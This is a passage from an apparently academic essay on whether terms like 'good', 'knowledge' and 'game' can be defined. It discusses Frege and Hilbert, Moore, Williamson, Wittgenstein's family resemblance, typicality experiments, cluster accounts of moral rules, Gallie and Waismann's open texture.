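3. There are three points that do not all lie on one line.

These are true of the points and lines we draw at school. They are also true of three people, Ann, Ben and Cara, if "point" means a person, "line" means a pair of people, and a person "lies on" a pair by belonging to it. Hilbert welcomed this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* quotes a letter to Frege in which he wrote that his points could be "love, law, chimney-sweep", and that Pythagoras' theorem would hold for them as long as the axioms did.

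This freedom lets geometers prove that one statement does not follow from others. Under the axiom of parallels, for any line and any point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the first line. With three people this is false, because the pairs that include Cara, Ann–Cara and Ben–Cara, both share a member with Ann–Ben. If a fourth person, Dev, joins them, Cara–Dev is the only pair with Cara in it that shares no member with Ann–Ben, and the same holds for every other choice of pair and person. The three axioms above are true of both groups, but the axiom of parallels is true only of the group of four, so nobody can prove or disprove it from those three.

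Hilbert used the same technique, with numbers in place of people, to show that the axiom of parallels does not follow from his other axioms. Earlier geometers had spent centuries trying to prove the axiom, often by looking for a better analysis of "straight line". People who think we should stop looking for an analysis of "knowledge" take encouragement from this history.

Logicians say that axioms like Hilbert's give an *implicit definition* of their terms, because "point", "line" and "lies on" can stand for anything that makes all the axioms true together. In *On the Foundations of Geometry*, first published in German in 1903, Frege (1960) objected that this fixes no particular meaning. He compared the axioms to a system of equations with several unknowns, and asked how we know that it has a solution, or that it has only one. He also asked whether his watch was a point. Under Hilbert's first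 axiom, two points determine a line, but Frege could apply this to his watch only if he already knew that something else was a point and what a line was.

Frege contrasted describing a word by its laws with properly defining it. Two whole numbers are congruent modulo 3 if 3 divides their difference. From this definition we can work out that 2 and 8 are congruent modulo 3, because 8 − 2 = 6. We might instead know only some laws of congruence: every number is congruent to itself, numbers congruent to the same number are congruent to each other, and adding congruent numbers to congruent numbers gives congruent sums. We could not then tell whether 2 and 8 are congruent, because ordinary equality also obeys these laws, and 2 does not equal 8.

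His other complaint was that a law cannot bring anything into existence. If it could, we could introduce the word "god" with the axioms "every god is omnipotent" and "there is at least one god", and so prove that God exists. Hilbert thought that in mathematics, if axioms are consistent, the things they describe exist, but hardly anyone would extend this to other subjects. Someone who states consistent laws for goodness still has to show that something is good.

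Frege accepted that some terms could be left undefined. He thought the difference between an object and a concept too basic to define, and relied on his readers' cooperation to understand it. For him, axioms are truths about things we already grasp, so they cannot also give the words their meaning. Hilbert was closer to this view than his letter suggests. *The Frege–Hilbert controversy in context* (Rohr, 2023) shows that he regarded his work as an analysis of spatial intuition, so he did not choose his axioms arbitrarily. But mathematicians can usually ignore whether axioms describe things we already grasp, because they want theorems that hold for everything that fits the axioms. Someone who asks whether an act is good wants to know whether the word applies to a particular thing, as Frege did when he asked whether his watch was a point.

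Leaving a word undefined also removes its logical connections to other words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "Jones had a nightmare, but Jones didn't have a dream". If "nightmare" means a disturbing dream, this is a contradiction. If both words are undefined, it is a contradiction only once someone adds the law that every nightmare is a dream. In the same way, philosophers who leave "know" undefined have to state as a law that people know only truths.

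### Goodness as a simple quality

Moore held that "good" has to be a primitive because goodness has no parts. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he says he could describe a chimaera to someone who has never heard of one. It has a lioness's head and body, a goat's head growing from its back and a snake for a tail, and the listener already knows those animals. Nobody can describe yellow this way to someone who has never seen it. Physicists can say which vibrations of light make people see yellow, but people had to notice the colour before anyone could discover the vibrations. Moore thought goodness was simple in the same way. He did not deny that one can report how people use the word, or translate it into German as *gut*.

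He still had a great deal to say about good things. In *The Ideal*, the book's last chapter, he names personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty as by far the most valuable things we know. He also proposed laws about how goodness behaves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) sets out. One concerns wholes. If enjoying beauty has value *a* and the existence of the beautiful thing has value *b*, then enjoying a beautiful thing that really exists has value *a* + *b* + *c*, where the extra *c* belongs to the combination and to neither part. Four others concern attitudes:

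- If something is good, loving it for its own sake is good.
- If something is evil, hating it for its own sake is good.
- If something is evil, loving it for its own sake is evil, as when a sadist enjoys someone's pain.
- If something is good, hating it for its own sake is evil, as when someone envies another's happiness.

Frege's objection applies exactly to these four laws, which share the permutation problem that Michael Smith found in lists of moral truisms. Exchanging "good" and "evil" throughout turns the first law into the third and the second into the fourth, and vice versa. The list stays the same, so someone who learned the two words only from these laws could not tell which was which. A harmless case of the same problem occurs in projective plane geometry, where any two lines meet and swapping "point" and "line" in any theorem also gives a theorem.

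To tell good from evil, one has to add laws that no longer hold when the two words are swapped. Moore's claim that personal affection is good is one such law, and so is the principle that we ought to produce as much good as possible. The first is a judgement about a particular kind of thing, and people could dispute it. The second uses another moral word, "ought", which needs a meaning of its own.

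Philosophers have disagreed about whether to start from "good" or "ought". Before Moore, Sidgwick had taken "ought" as basic and defined the good as what one ought to desire. In 1903 Moore instead defined what one ought to do as whatever will produce the most good. Russell soon pointed out that Moore's open question argument counts against this definition, because "we ought to do what produces the most good" doesn't just mean that what produces the most good produces the most good. Moore agreed, and afterwards treated "ought" as a separate concept. W. D. Ross also left both words undefined.

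More recently, T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit have taken the idea of a reason as basic. Scanlon describes a reason for something as a consideration that counts in favour of it, and admits that if someone asks how it counts in favour, he can only answer that it provides a reason. He then explains the value of a thing by saying that its other features give us reasons to want it, admire it or protect it. Roger Crisp gave a counterexample to this definition of value, in which a demon will hurt you badly unless you prefer a saucer of mud. You have an excellent reason to prefer the mud, but it isn't valuable in itself. Defenders have found it hard to exclude such reasons without mentioning value. Leaving a word undefined therefore protects that word from counterexamples, but not the definitions that use it.

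### Williamson: knowledge as the starting point

Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) makes the best-known case for leaving "know" undefined. Williamson recalls that when he presented the idea at the University of New Mexico in 1994, one professor said they would give up philosophy if they thought he was right.

He argues that we should expect most words to lack a non-circular definition, and that "bachelor" is unusual in having one. Knowledge has necessary conditions, such as truth and belief, but these need not add up to a definition. Being coloured is necessary for being red, yet the only thing we can add to "coloured" to get "red" is "red" itself. Belief could likewise be necessary for knowledge without being a component of it. He also takes the repeated failure to define knowledge since Gettier as evidence that no correct analysis exists.

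The idea that knowledge is indefinable is much older than Gettier's article, and its early defenders were not reacting to a run of counterexamples. Verhaegh quotes the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard, who wrote that any attempt to analyse knowledge in terms of something else "must end in describing something which is not ...". Peter Coffey's introduction to epistemology and R. I. Aaron's *The Nature of Knowing* contain the same claim. Their view fitted the doctrine that knowing is not a kind of believing, which A. E. Taylor defended in his 1928 presidential address to the Aristotelian Society. Williamson doesn't need that doctrine, since he can allow that whoever knows something also believes it.

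Williamson still gives an exact description of knowledge. An attitude is *factive* if one can have it only towards truths. Remembering is factive, because you can't remember that you locked the door if you didn't. Seeing that something is so is factive too, but believing and hoping are not. Williamson holds that knowing is the most general factive mental state, which amounts to two laws:

1. Knowing is a factive mental state.
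2. Anyone who is in any factive mental state towards a claim knows that claim.

So if you see or remember that it rained, you know that it rained. Unlike Moore's laws about good and evil, these two laws cannot fit different concepts. Suppose an invented verb, "to blick", obeys both. Knowing is a factive mental state, so anyone who knows something blicks it, by the second law for blicking. Blicking is also a factive mental state, so anyone who blicks something knows it, by the second law for knowing. The two verbs therefore apply in exactly the same cases.

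The argument assumes that we can already tell which states are mental. Believing truly is factive, because a person can truly believe only truths. If it were also a mental state, the second law would imply that every true belief is knowledge, including the lucky guess of Malcolm's friend about water in the gorge. Williamson replies that believing truly is not a mental state, because it combines something in the mind with a fact outside it. Critics can say the same about knowing, which also depends on facts outside the mind, so Williamson has to argue that knowing doesn't divide into an inner and an outer part. The laws fix the meaning of "know" only for people who accept this last argument.

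*Has Williamson's Claim that Knowledge Is the most General Factive Mental State* (2021) discusses attempts to find direct counterexamples to the second law, which would be factive mental states that are not cases of knowing. A possible example is Henry, who looks at the one real barn among the fakes. If he sees that it is a barn but doesn't know that it is, the law is false. Williamson's supporters can reply that he sees a barn but doesn't see *that* it is a barn.

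### What follows if knowledge comes first

Krista Lawlor, reviewing the book *Knowledge First?*, describes knowledge in Williamson's account as an "unexplained explainer". An undefined term is worth having if it explains other things, and Williamson's main example is evidence. He holds that a person's evidence is exactly what that person knows.

Williamson supports this with an example. You watch a film of balls being drawn from a bag, and every ball so far has been red. You infer that the next one, which you haven't seen yet, was also red. Even if that belief is justified and true, your evidence leaves open that this ball was black, whereas it rules out that the first ball was black. So a justified true belief isn't necessarily part of your evidence. Williamson's explanation is that you know the colour of the first ball but not of the unseen one.

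On Williamson's account, the friend's evidence in Malcolm's gorge example depends on whether the gorge still has water. The fact that there is water is part of his evidence if there is water and he knows it, but not if the gorge has dried up. The friend saw plenty of water that morning in both versions, and he can't tell from the inside which evidence he has. We would usually say that his evidence is the same in both. Many philosophers find Williamson's view hard to accept, because they think that two people to whom everything seems the same must have the same evidence.

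Williamson, in *E = K, but what about R?*, answers that how things seem to a person is a poor standard. Holocaust deniers lack evidence for their claim. But if evidence consisted of how things seem, or of what a person is certain of, a denier who was consistent and blinkered enough might have plenty of it.

Williamson also reverses the old order of explanation for justification. *Should Knowledge Come First?* (2014) describes the programme as understanding evidence and justification in terms of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge-First Theories of Justification* surveys more than a dozen ways of doing this. On the most direct version, a belief is justified only if it is knowledge. Smith's false belief that Jones will get the job was then never justified, and Gettier's first assumption is wrong. But most people would say the belief was justified, because Smith had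 the company president's word. As with Scanlon's account of value, leaving one word undefined has moved the counterexamples to the words explained in terms of it.

### Does failure so far show that no definition exists?

Williamson's argument from past failures is weaker than it looks. Verhaegh's history dates the search for necessary and sufficient conditions to the 1940s, so in 2000 it was about fifty years old. Most of the attempts also began with true belief and looked for something to add, so their failures are weaker evidence than the failures of different methods would be. The attempts would also have failed if "know" had no exact boundary. Williamson himself thinks that the word is vague, but a philosopher who attributes the failures to vagueness alone need not suppose that knowledge is basic.

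Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a term cannot be defined from a given set of others. In 1900 the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa showed that this can be done by finding two interpretations that agree on all the other terms but differ on this one. His method shows, for example, that "less than" cannot be defined for the positive and negative whole numbers using only addition. If every number is replaced by its negative, every true addition stays true, so 2 + 3 = 5 becomes −2 + −3 = −5. But the order is reversed, since 2 is less than 3 and −2 is greater than −3. Any definition that used only addition would hold for 2 and 3 exactly when it held for −2 and −3, so it could not be a definition of "less than".

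Gettier's cases resemble this. Smith and another applicant have equally good evidence that Jones will get the job, and both infer from this that the winner has ten coins in his pocket. The other applicant is right that Jones will get the job, but Smith is wrong. Both have a justified true belief about the winner, but only the other applicant has knowledge. So if we trust the judgement about Smith, no definition that uses only those three conditions can be correct. The pair doesn't rule out definitions that use other terms, just as Padoa's method rules out definitions only in a given vocabulary. Turri and Sosa add "because" to the conditions, so refuting their definitions would take a new pair.

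A general proof that knowledge cannot be defined would need two cases alike in every other respect that differed only in whether the person knows. Most philosophers think there are no such cases, because something must *make* the difference between knowing and not knowing. If they are right, a complete list of the possible cases of knowledge, each described in other terms, would state necessary and sufficient conditions, but it would be infinitely long and useless. Williamson needs to show that no short, informative definition exists, and neither Padoa's method nor the record of failed definitions establishes that.

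The Dutch logician Evert Beth proved in 1953 that, in standard (first-order) logic, if a theory's laws completely fix where a term applies, given where all the other terms apply, then the theory also yields an ordinary if-and-only-if definition of that term. The laws of such a theory therefore can't fully determine the use of a word that has no definition in the theory's other terms. Williamson's laws for "know" don't belong to a first-order theory, but they illustrate the point, because they imply that S knows that *p* if and only if S is in some factive mental state towards *p*. He can accept this because he doesn't offer it as an analysis of "know" into simpler concepts. A child can understand "know" with no idea of what a factive mental state is.

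### Settling a disputed case

Laws can sometimes settle a case without a definition. Suppose you hold one of a million lottery tickets, and exactly one will win. If you knew before the draw that yours would lose, then on Williamson's account that fact would be part of your evidence. On that evidence your chance of winning would be zero, and you would have no reason to keep the ticket. But it would be silly to throw it away, so you don't know that it will lose. Someone who was unsure whether "know" applied here could work it out from being sure that they should keep the ticket. However, the same reasoning suggests that you don't know your car is still where you parked it, because there is a tiny chance that a thief has taken it, and most people would say that you do know.

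The case of Henry's barn is harder. By Williamson's laws, Henry knows that it is a barn if he sees that it is one. But anyone who doubts that he knows this will also doubt that he sees *that* it is a barn, so the laws only move the dispute from "knows" to "sees that". A definition such as Nozick's does settle the case, because Henry's belief fails its first condition, but it may settle it wrongly.

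Moore's change of mind shows the same difficulty with "good". In *Principia Ethica* he judged it better for a beautiful world to exist than an ugly one, even if nobody ever saw either. In his *Ethics* of 1912 he held that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some consciousness, which implies that the unseen beautiful world is not good in itself. Both judgements are consistent with his laws about wholes and attitudes, and he had no definition to test them against.

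## The view that these words have no exact boundary to capture

Perhaps neither of Moore's two answers about the unseen beautiful world was a mistake, because the way people use "good" doesn't settle such a case. On this view, exact definitions keep failing because these everyday words have no exact boundaries, so any exact definition must misdescribe them somewhere. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) is the best-known source of this idea.

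### What games have in common

Wittgenstein asks what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games have in common. He tells readers to look for a common feature rather than assume there must be one. Chess and tennis have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it does not win or lose. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is fun, but it involves hardly any skill or luck. Each game is like some of the others, yet Wittgenstein finds no feature that all of them share.

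Wittgenstein calls this pattern *family resemblance*, because relatives can resemble each other in build, eye colour or way of walking without all sharing any one trait. He also compares it to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, although no single fibre runs its whole length. Someone could object that all games have something in common because each has at least one feature on a long list. He replies that this is only playing with words, like saying that something runs through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres.

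People use "game" successfully although nobody has said exactly what counts as a game. If you point to a spot in a city square and tell a friend "Stand roughly there", the instruction works without a chalk line. We can draw a boundary for a special purpose, for example by fixing one pace at 75 cm, but people could measure in paces before anyone did so. If you ask someone to teach your children a game and they teach the children to gamble with dice, you can rightly object that you didn't mean that sort of game, even if you hadn't thought of dice when you asked.

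Wittgenstein thinks ethics is an extreme case of concepts with blurred boundaries. If a picture shows a blurred red rectangle, several sharp rectangles would be fair copies of it. But if all the colours run together, a circle or a heart would do as well as a rectangle, and he thinks anyone who looks for definitions in ethics is in this position. He recommends asking from what examples we learned a word like "good", which should make it easier to see that the word has "a family of meanings".

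Games may share a feature that people have failed to notice. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits summed up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for example, could carry the ball to the hole, but they accept a rule that makes them use clubs. The definition covers chess, patience and the child with the ball. It seems to leave out ring-a-ring-a-roses, in which the children have no goal to reach. A supporter of Suits can say that it is a dance with a song, not a game. A supporter of Wittgenstein can answer that people do call it a game, so Suits has given the word a boundary that it doesn't have in ordinary use.

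In *Family Resemblance*, McGinn agrees with Wittgenstein that only various similarities unite games, but thinks philosophers should drop the phrase "family resemblance". The comparison with families is misleading in one way, because people belong to a family mainly by descent, so a stranger who looks just like your cousins is still not your cousin.

Williamson disagrees more deeply, holding that vague words do have exact boundaries but that nobody can know where they are. He argues that anyone who denies these boundaries has to give up the logical principle that everything either is a game or is not. If he is right, we still could not write a definition that we knew matched the boundary.

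### Must the definition come first?

Socrates wanted a definition of holiness so that he could use it to judge any act. In a 1966 article on the *Euthyphro*, Geach argued that this gets things the wrong way round. Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes the two assumptions that Geach found in Plato's Socrates:

- If you know that you are applying a word correctly, you must be able to give a general criterion for applying it.
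- It is no use trying to arrive at a word's meaning by giving examples.

Geach gave the name *Socratic fallacy* to the assumption that knowledge requires definitions. We know "heaps of things", he wrote, without being able to define the words we use to express them. He thought a discussion can succeed if people agree on examples and look for a criterion that fits them, or agree on a criterion and use it to judge examples. If they agree on neither, they don't know whether they mean the same thing by the word.

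Scholars dispute whether Socrates made the first assumption. In Plato's *Laches*, he grants that soldiers who hold their place in the line are brave, and asks what they have in common with other brave people. Some scholars conclude that he needs a definition only for difficult cases, such as that of Euthyphro's father. Wolfsdorf disagrees, citing the *Hippias Major*, where Socrates recalls praising parts of some speeches as beautiful and criticising others as ugly. Someone asked how he could tell which were which without being able to say what the beautiful is, and he went away angry with himself. Wolfsdorf argues that nothing suggests these were difficult cases, and that Socrates would have had no reason to be angry if he had thought he could know ordinary cases without a definition.

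In *Examples in Epistemology*, Burnyeat (1977) accepts that Socrates gave definitions this priority, but denies that it makes his discussions futile. When Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is true belief, Socrates describes a jury that reaches the right verdict without knowing what happened. Theaetetus agrees that the jury has true belief but not knowledge, so he gives up the definition, though he could have kept it and denied the example. Socrates is testing whether one person's beliefs fit together, so he needs only examples that person accepts, and this is enough to meet Geach's condition. But until the inquiry succeeds, any of these beliefs may have to be given up, so none is secure enough to count as knowledge.

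*Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* defends Plato similarly, arguing that for him anyone who claims to know something must be able to explain it. People may not know in this demanding sense that their examples are genuine, but they can still use them to look for a definition.

Burnyeat thinks that Socrates' method suits "knowledge" less well than words like "courage" and "justice", because people disagree about what those words apply to. In lectures of 1910–11, Moore said that he knew a particular pencil existed, and that this was more certain than any philosophical principle that implied he didn't. On Moore's view, we can identify examples of knowledge before we define it. Burnyeat replies that Moore needs to explain why examples should have this authority, since otherwise he is bullying people into accepting them.

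Even if Geach is right, "good" and "knowledge" may have exact definitions, just as "circle" has one that children don't need to know to use the word. To show that a word has no definition, one needs evidence about the things it applies to or about how people apply it. Psychologists began to collect such evidence in the 1970s.

### Typical vehicles and typical odd numbers

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested Wittgenstein's idea experimentally, using six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) with 20 items in each. A separate group of people had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of the category. Among vehicles, cars ranked first and elevators last.

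Rosch and Mervis gave 400 psychology students six items each, one from each of six categories, and 90 seconds per item to list its attributes. They scored each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it. If 12 of the 20 vehicles had wheels, "has wheels" scored 12. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' scores, so it was high if the item shared many attributes with many other members of its category.

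In every category, the items with the highest family resemblance scores tended to be the most typical. The correlations between the two rankings ran from 0.84 to 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. Four of the categories had a single attribute that applied to all 20 items, and two had none. The fruits all shared the attribute "you eat it", which is also true of many foods that are not fruits.

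The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, but the five least typical had only two. Rosch and Mervis think people feel sure that all members of a category share something because the examples that come to mind are the most typical ones, which do share a lot.

These results show that people don't readily produce a common feature in 90 seconds. They don't rule out a less obvious one, such as the unnecessary obstacles in Suits's definition. Rosch and Mervis remark that an ingenious philosopher can always invent defining attributes for a category.

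Many people have also drawn a quicker conclusion from typicality:

1. If a word had an exact definition, everything that met the definition would be an equally good example.
2. People rate some examples as better than others.
3. So the word has no exact definition.

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, showed that step 1 is false. They repeated earlier typicality experiments with four exactly defined categories (odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures) alongside sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables. In every category, people rated some members as better examples than others. In experiments of this kind, people rate 400 as a better even number than 798. They also confirmed more quickly that the more typical members belonged. In a third experiment, new participants were first asked whether being an odd number was a matter of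 degree. They treated "odd number" as well defined, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a concept may have both a core that determines what belongs to it and a procedure for recognising members quickly. The core of "odd number" is exact, but the procedure may work best with small, familiar numbers. Typicality ratings may reflect only the procedure, so they cannot show whether "fruit" or "knowledge" has an exact core.

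In another experiment, Rosch and Mervis showed 150 students pictures of cars, chairs and other everyday objects. The students listed many attributes that all the cars or all the chairs shared. Yet the more typical members of each category shared more of the remaining attributes with the other members. So people judge some members of a category more typical than others even when all the members have a great deal in common.

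### Does the psychology undercut the search for definitions?

Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, report that some philosophers, including Stich, took research on concepts as a reason to rethink how they approach ethics and the mind. Bishop (1992), in *The Possibility of Conceptual Clarity in Philosophy*, argues that the cycle of definition, counterexample and repair, which he calls *counterexample philosophy*, cannot achieve either of its usual aims.

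One aim of a definition is to describe how a concept is built up in people's minds. Bishop says that this is an empirical question, and that nobody would study the structure of iron by proposing definitions and looking for counterexamples. He adds that the evidence is against concepts being made of necessary and sufficient conditions. People take longer to confirm that a chicken is a bird than that a robin is, but they are quicker to confirm that a chicken is an animal than that a robin is. The delay in the first case therefore cannot come from "chicken" alone being a more complicated concept that takes longer to check.

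Bishop prefers a model in which each feature has a weight. The mind adds up the weights of the features that match until they reach a threshold, and a robin reaches the threshold for "bird" sooner than a chicken does.

The experiments on odd numbers weaken this argument. Participants were also quicker to confirm the more typical members of exactly defined categories such as "odd number", so their speed may depend on how they recognise a member rather than on what makes it one. Psychologists can explain the results for robins and chickens by a quick recognition procedure, whether or not "bird" also has a definition.

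The other aim is to find conditions that pick out the right things, however people store the concept. Bishop has a different argument against this. Suppose a word applies to anything that meets one of several descriptions, as "vehicle" might apply to whatever has wheels and an engine, or floats and carries people, or slides over snow. An ordinary definition needs conditions that all these things meet and that nothing else meets in full. The more things a word covers, the fewer conditions they are likely to share. Crows, for example, have more in common than birds in general. Philosophers want their definitions to cover every possible case, so they are unlikely to find enough shared conditions. Bishop sees the record since Plato as confirming this.

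Bishop makes an exception for mathematics, where infinitely many things can share an exact condition because the subject is so orderly. He then assumes that the words philosophers define are more like "vehicle" than like "even number", and says that anyone who disagrees has the burden of proof. His opponents will not accept that assumption. If Turri's definition of knowledge is correct, all cases of knowledge share an exact condition, however many there are. Bishop's argument gives a reason to expect definitions to fail, but it cannot show that any particular one does.

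Bishop also reports the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's argument about why definitions fail in imagined cases. We decide whether someone is the same person as before by their body and their personality, which in practice go together. If a story puts one person's personality into another's body, there is no clear answer to which person it is, because nobody has needed one. Something similar may be true of "know". A careful person's reasons are usually connected with the truth, but in Gettier's stories they are not. However, most epistemologists find it clear whether "know" applies in Gettier's cases, so this explanation fits the disputed barn case better.

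*Concepts Don't Work That Way*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a popular version of the argument. It claims that the brain does not store concepts as necessary and sufficient conditions, so philosophers have been using their intuitions to look for conditions that don't exist. The post relies partly on typicality, but it also cites better evidence from McCloskey and Glucksberg's *Natural categories* (1978). In two sessions, thirty Princeton students judged whether items belonged to categories, such as whether an olive is a fruit. Between sessions, they changed their answers on 22% of the intermediate cases but fewer than 3% of the clear ones.

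The Princeton students judged membership, not typicality, so a quick recognition procedure explains their answers less easily. It is hard to imagine them changing their minds about whether 447 is odd. But people can also waver because they don't know the facts or because a word has two senses. Botanists, for example, count olives as fruit, while cooks usually don't.

One commenter replied that he had drawn circles for years before he learned the definition, and that the definition is correct however his brain recognised them. The post's author answered that many philosophers do mean something in the mind by "concept", but accepted that definitions by necessary and sufficient conditions can still be useful. So the argument is a problem for philosophers who claim to describe how people think, but it does not refute Gettier's opponents if they claim only that "know" applies to all and only justified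 true beliefs.

### Defining "moral rule" by a cluster of features

Family resemblance alone isn't enough to exclude things that a word doesn't cover. A war resembles chess, because it has opponents, strategy and usually a winner, but it isn't a game. *Cluster accounts* try to solve this problem by listing features and counting something as a member if it has enough of them. Wittgenstein comes close to this when he discusses the name "Moses". He might mean by it the man who did all or much of what the Bible relates of Moses, but he thinks we have not decided how much is enough.

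We can build a cluster account of "moral rule" from the marks that philosophers and psychologists have proposed one at a time. Suppose that a group's rule counts as moral if and only if it has at least three of these five features, as the group sees it:

1. Breaking the rule usually harms someone.
2. The rule would hold even if the authorities said otherwise.
3. It holds for everyone, everywhere.
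4. It takes precedence over other kinds of rule.
5. Guilt or resentment is appropriate when someone breaks it.

Here is how four rules might score:

| Rule | Harm | Whatever authorities say | Everyone | Precedence | Guilt or resentment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't torture people | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Don't wash a toilet with the flag | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
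| Drive on the left | yes | no | no | no | yes | 2 |
| Start with the outermost fork | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |

The second row follows the verdicts of Haidt's participants and assumes that they would also resent the act. A definition that required harm would exclude their rule, but the cluster account includes it. The account also covers Sartre's pupil if we apply it to single judgements. His conclusion that he ought to stay with his mother does not hold for everyone, but leaving would hurt her, no official could make leaving right, and he would feel guilty. No single feature is necessary, because a rule that lacks one of the five can still have three of the others.

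An account that counts a rule as moral if it has at least three of five features is still a definition by necessary and sufficient conditions. It means that a rule is moral if and only if it has features 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 4, or any of the other eight combinations of three. The account is as exact as its five features, so it can face counterexamples like any other definition.

The rule "Don't stare at the sun" scores three because breaking it harms someone (yourself), it holds whatever the authorities say, and it holds for everyone. The account therefore classes it as moral, but it is only sensible advice. We could repair the account by counting only harm to others, which would lower the rule's score to two.

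One of Hooker's examples is the rule against destroying a beautiful tree that nobody will ever see again. Suppose someone accepts this rule but thinks guilt and resentment are pointless, and would let other rules take precedence over it. Breaking the rule harms no other person, but the rule applies to everyone, whatever the authorities say. So it has exactly the same two features as the rule about the sun. If this person's rule is moral, as Hooker's remarks suggest, no choice of threshold or weights can include it and exclude the rule about the sun. By Padoa's reasoning, the five features are not enough. We would need to add a sixth, and then look for the next exception.

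A defender could require only that a rule have "enough" of the features, rather than a fixed number. This gives up exactness, so borderline cases no longer refute the account. But the sun and the tree remain a problem, because any version that treats rules with the same features alike has to classify them the same way.

The choice of how many features to require also supports Wittgenstein's view. If we required four instead of three, the rule about the flag would no longer count as moral, and we cannot tell from the ordinary use of "moral" which number is right.

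### Disagreeing about which example to follow

An unclear boundary does not explain why people argue so hard about some words. People care far more about what counts as justice than about whether olives count as fruit. The British philosopher W. B. Gallie tried to explain disputes like those over justice in "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956).

W. B. Gallie imagined a sport in which the title of champions goes to whichever team plays best, not to the one with the most points. One team relies on speed, another on accuracy and another on spin. All of them admire the same great team of the past, and each team's supporters say their own team best carries on its achievement. Supporters can give reasons for their claims, and some people change sides, but there is no neutral way to decide who the champions are.

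Gallie thought words like "democracy", "art" and "social justice" work like "champions". To call a country democratic is usually to praise it, and people praise it for several things, such as majority rule, equal access to office and active citizens. They weigh these differently, and they can revise their views as circumstances change. Each side knows others use the word differently, but all claim to follow the same tradition or example.

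We can extend this account to "a good person". Suppose two sisters regard their kind and honest grandmother as the model of a good person. They later disagree about a neighbour who tells comforting lies. One thinks he is a good man because he is as kind as their grandmother was, while the other denies it because he lacks her honesty. A definition that puts kindness first would reflect only one sister's view, rather than a meaning they share. If Gallie's account applies, a neutral definition cannot settle their dispute.

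The obvious reply is that the sisters must share something, or they would not disagree at all. If one person says that banks lend money and another says that banks have reeds growing on them, they are only using "bank" in two senses. Geach made a similar point about discussions in which people agree on neither examples nor criteria. Gallie accepts this, and answers that the sisters' shared example makes their dispute about one thing.

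If people share that much, perhaps we can define what they share. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished the *concept* of justice from people's *conceptions* of it. He thought that people with rival conceptions could agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and strike a proper balance between competing claims. They would still disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. So a neutral definition may be possible, but it leaves the disputed cases open, as Gert and Gert's definition of morality does.

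One side of a long dispute may also be right. Perhaps one sister has understood better what made their grandmother good. To rule this out, Gallie's supporters would have to show that both sisters follow her example equally faithfully.

People may not even need a shared example. The visitor and the local on Moral Twin Earth have none, and share only the use of "right" to decide what to do. That may be enough for them to disagree, but it does not show which acts are right.

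Gallie's account fits "know" less well than it fits "good". Calling a belief knowledge is a kind of praise, but people do not usually support rival models of knowledge, and they agree about most ordinary cases. People who disagree about whether Henry knows he is looking at a barn probably still agree about ordinary sightings of barns.

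## Definitions as rules of thumb: how to reason with exceptions

A definition used as a rule of thumb only has to hold for the most part. One such rule is "a justified true belief is knowledge, unless its truth was luck". Suppose Ana glances at a railway station clock, which shows ten past three. It is ten past three, she believes it, and station clocks are usually right, so by this rule she knows the time. But Russell pointed out in 1948 that a person can look at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. If this clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago, Ana has the same justified true belief but doesn't know the time. Someone who offers the rule expects such exceptions and doesn't give it up because of them.

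Aristotle thought ethics should aim at generalizations that allow exceptions. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he writes that an educated person looks for only as much precision as the subject allows. He adds that it is as foolish to accept merely persuasive arguments from a mathematician as to demand proofs from an orator. Courage and wealth are good, but each has destroyed some people, so he concludes that claims about what is good hold only "for the most part". However, he held that theft, adultery and murder are always wrong.

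Mathematical claims can have exceptions too, but mathematicians can often list them. "Every prime number except 2 is odd" is exact because it includes its exception. A rule of thumb is different only if nobody can list all its exceptions beforehand. Aristotle saw this difficulty with laws, which legislators have to write in general terms. He wanted judges to decide unforeseen cases as the legislators would have if they had been there. He compared this to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

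### Cases that no definition foresees

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that there will always be unforeseen cases for most words for things in the world. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his best-known example. Waismann finds what seems to be a cat in the next room, but the animal later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The way people have used "cat" so far doesn't settle whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

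Waismann called this feature of words *open texture*. He distinguished it from vagueness, which we can remove with more accurate rules, such as calling a man tall if and only if he is at least 1.835 metres in height. We can't remove open texture this way, because we don't know where the next doubt will come from. Nobody had to ask whether a child's "real" mother was the woman who produced the egg or the one who gave birth until doctors made it possible for these to be different women. Waismann contrasted such words with geometry, where the lengths of a triangle's three sides describe it completely.

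A similar surprise could arise with "know". Suppose people could buy an implant that made them believe the correct answer to any geography question as soon as someone asked it. Does an owner who has never thought about Mongolia already know its capital? She would answer at once, as people do when they know something, but so would someone who looked it up quickly. Her answer would not be true by luck, so the exception for luck doesn't settle the question.

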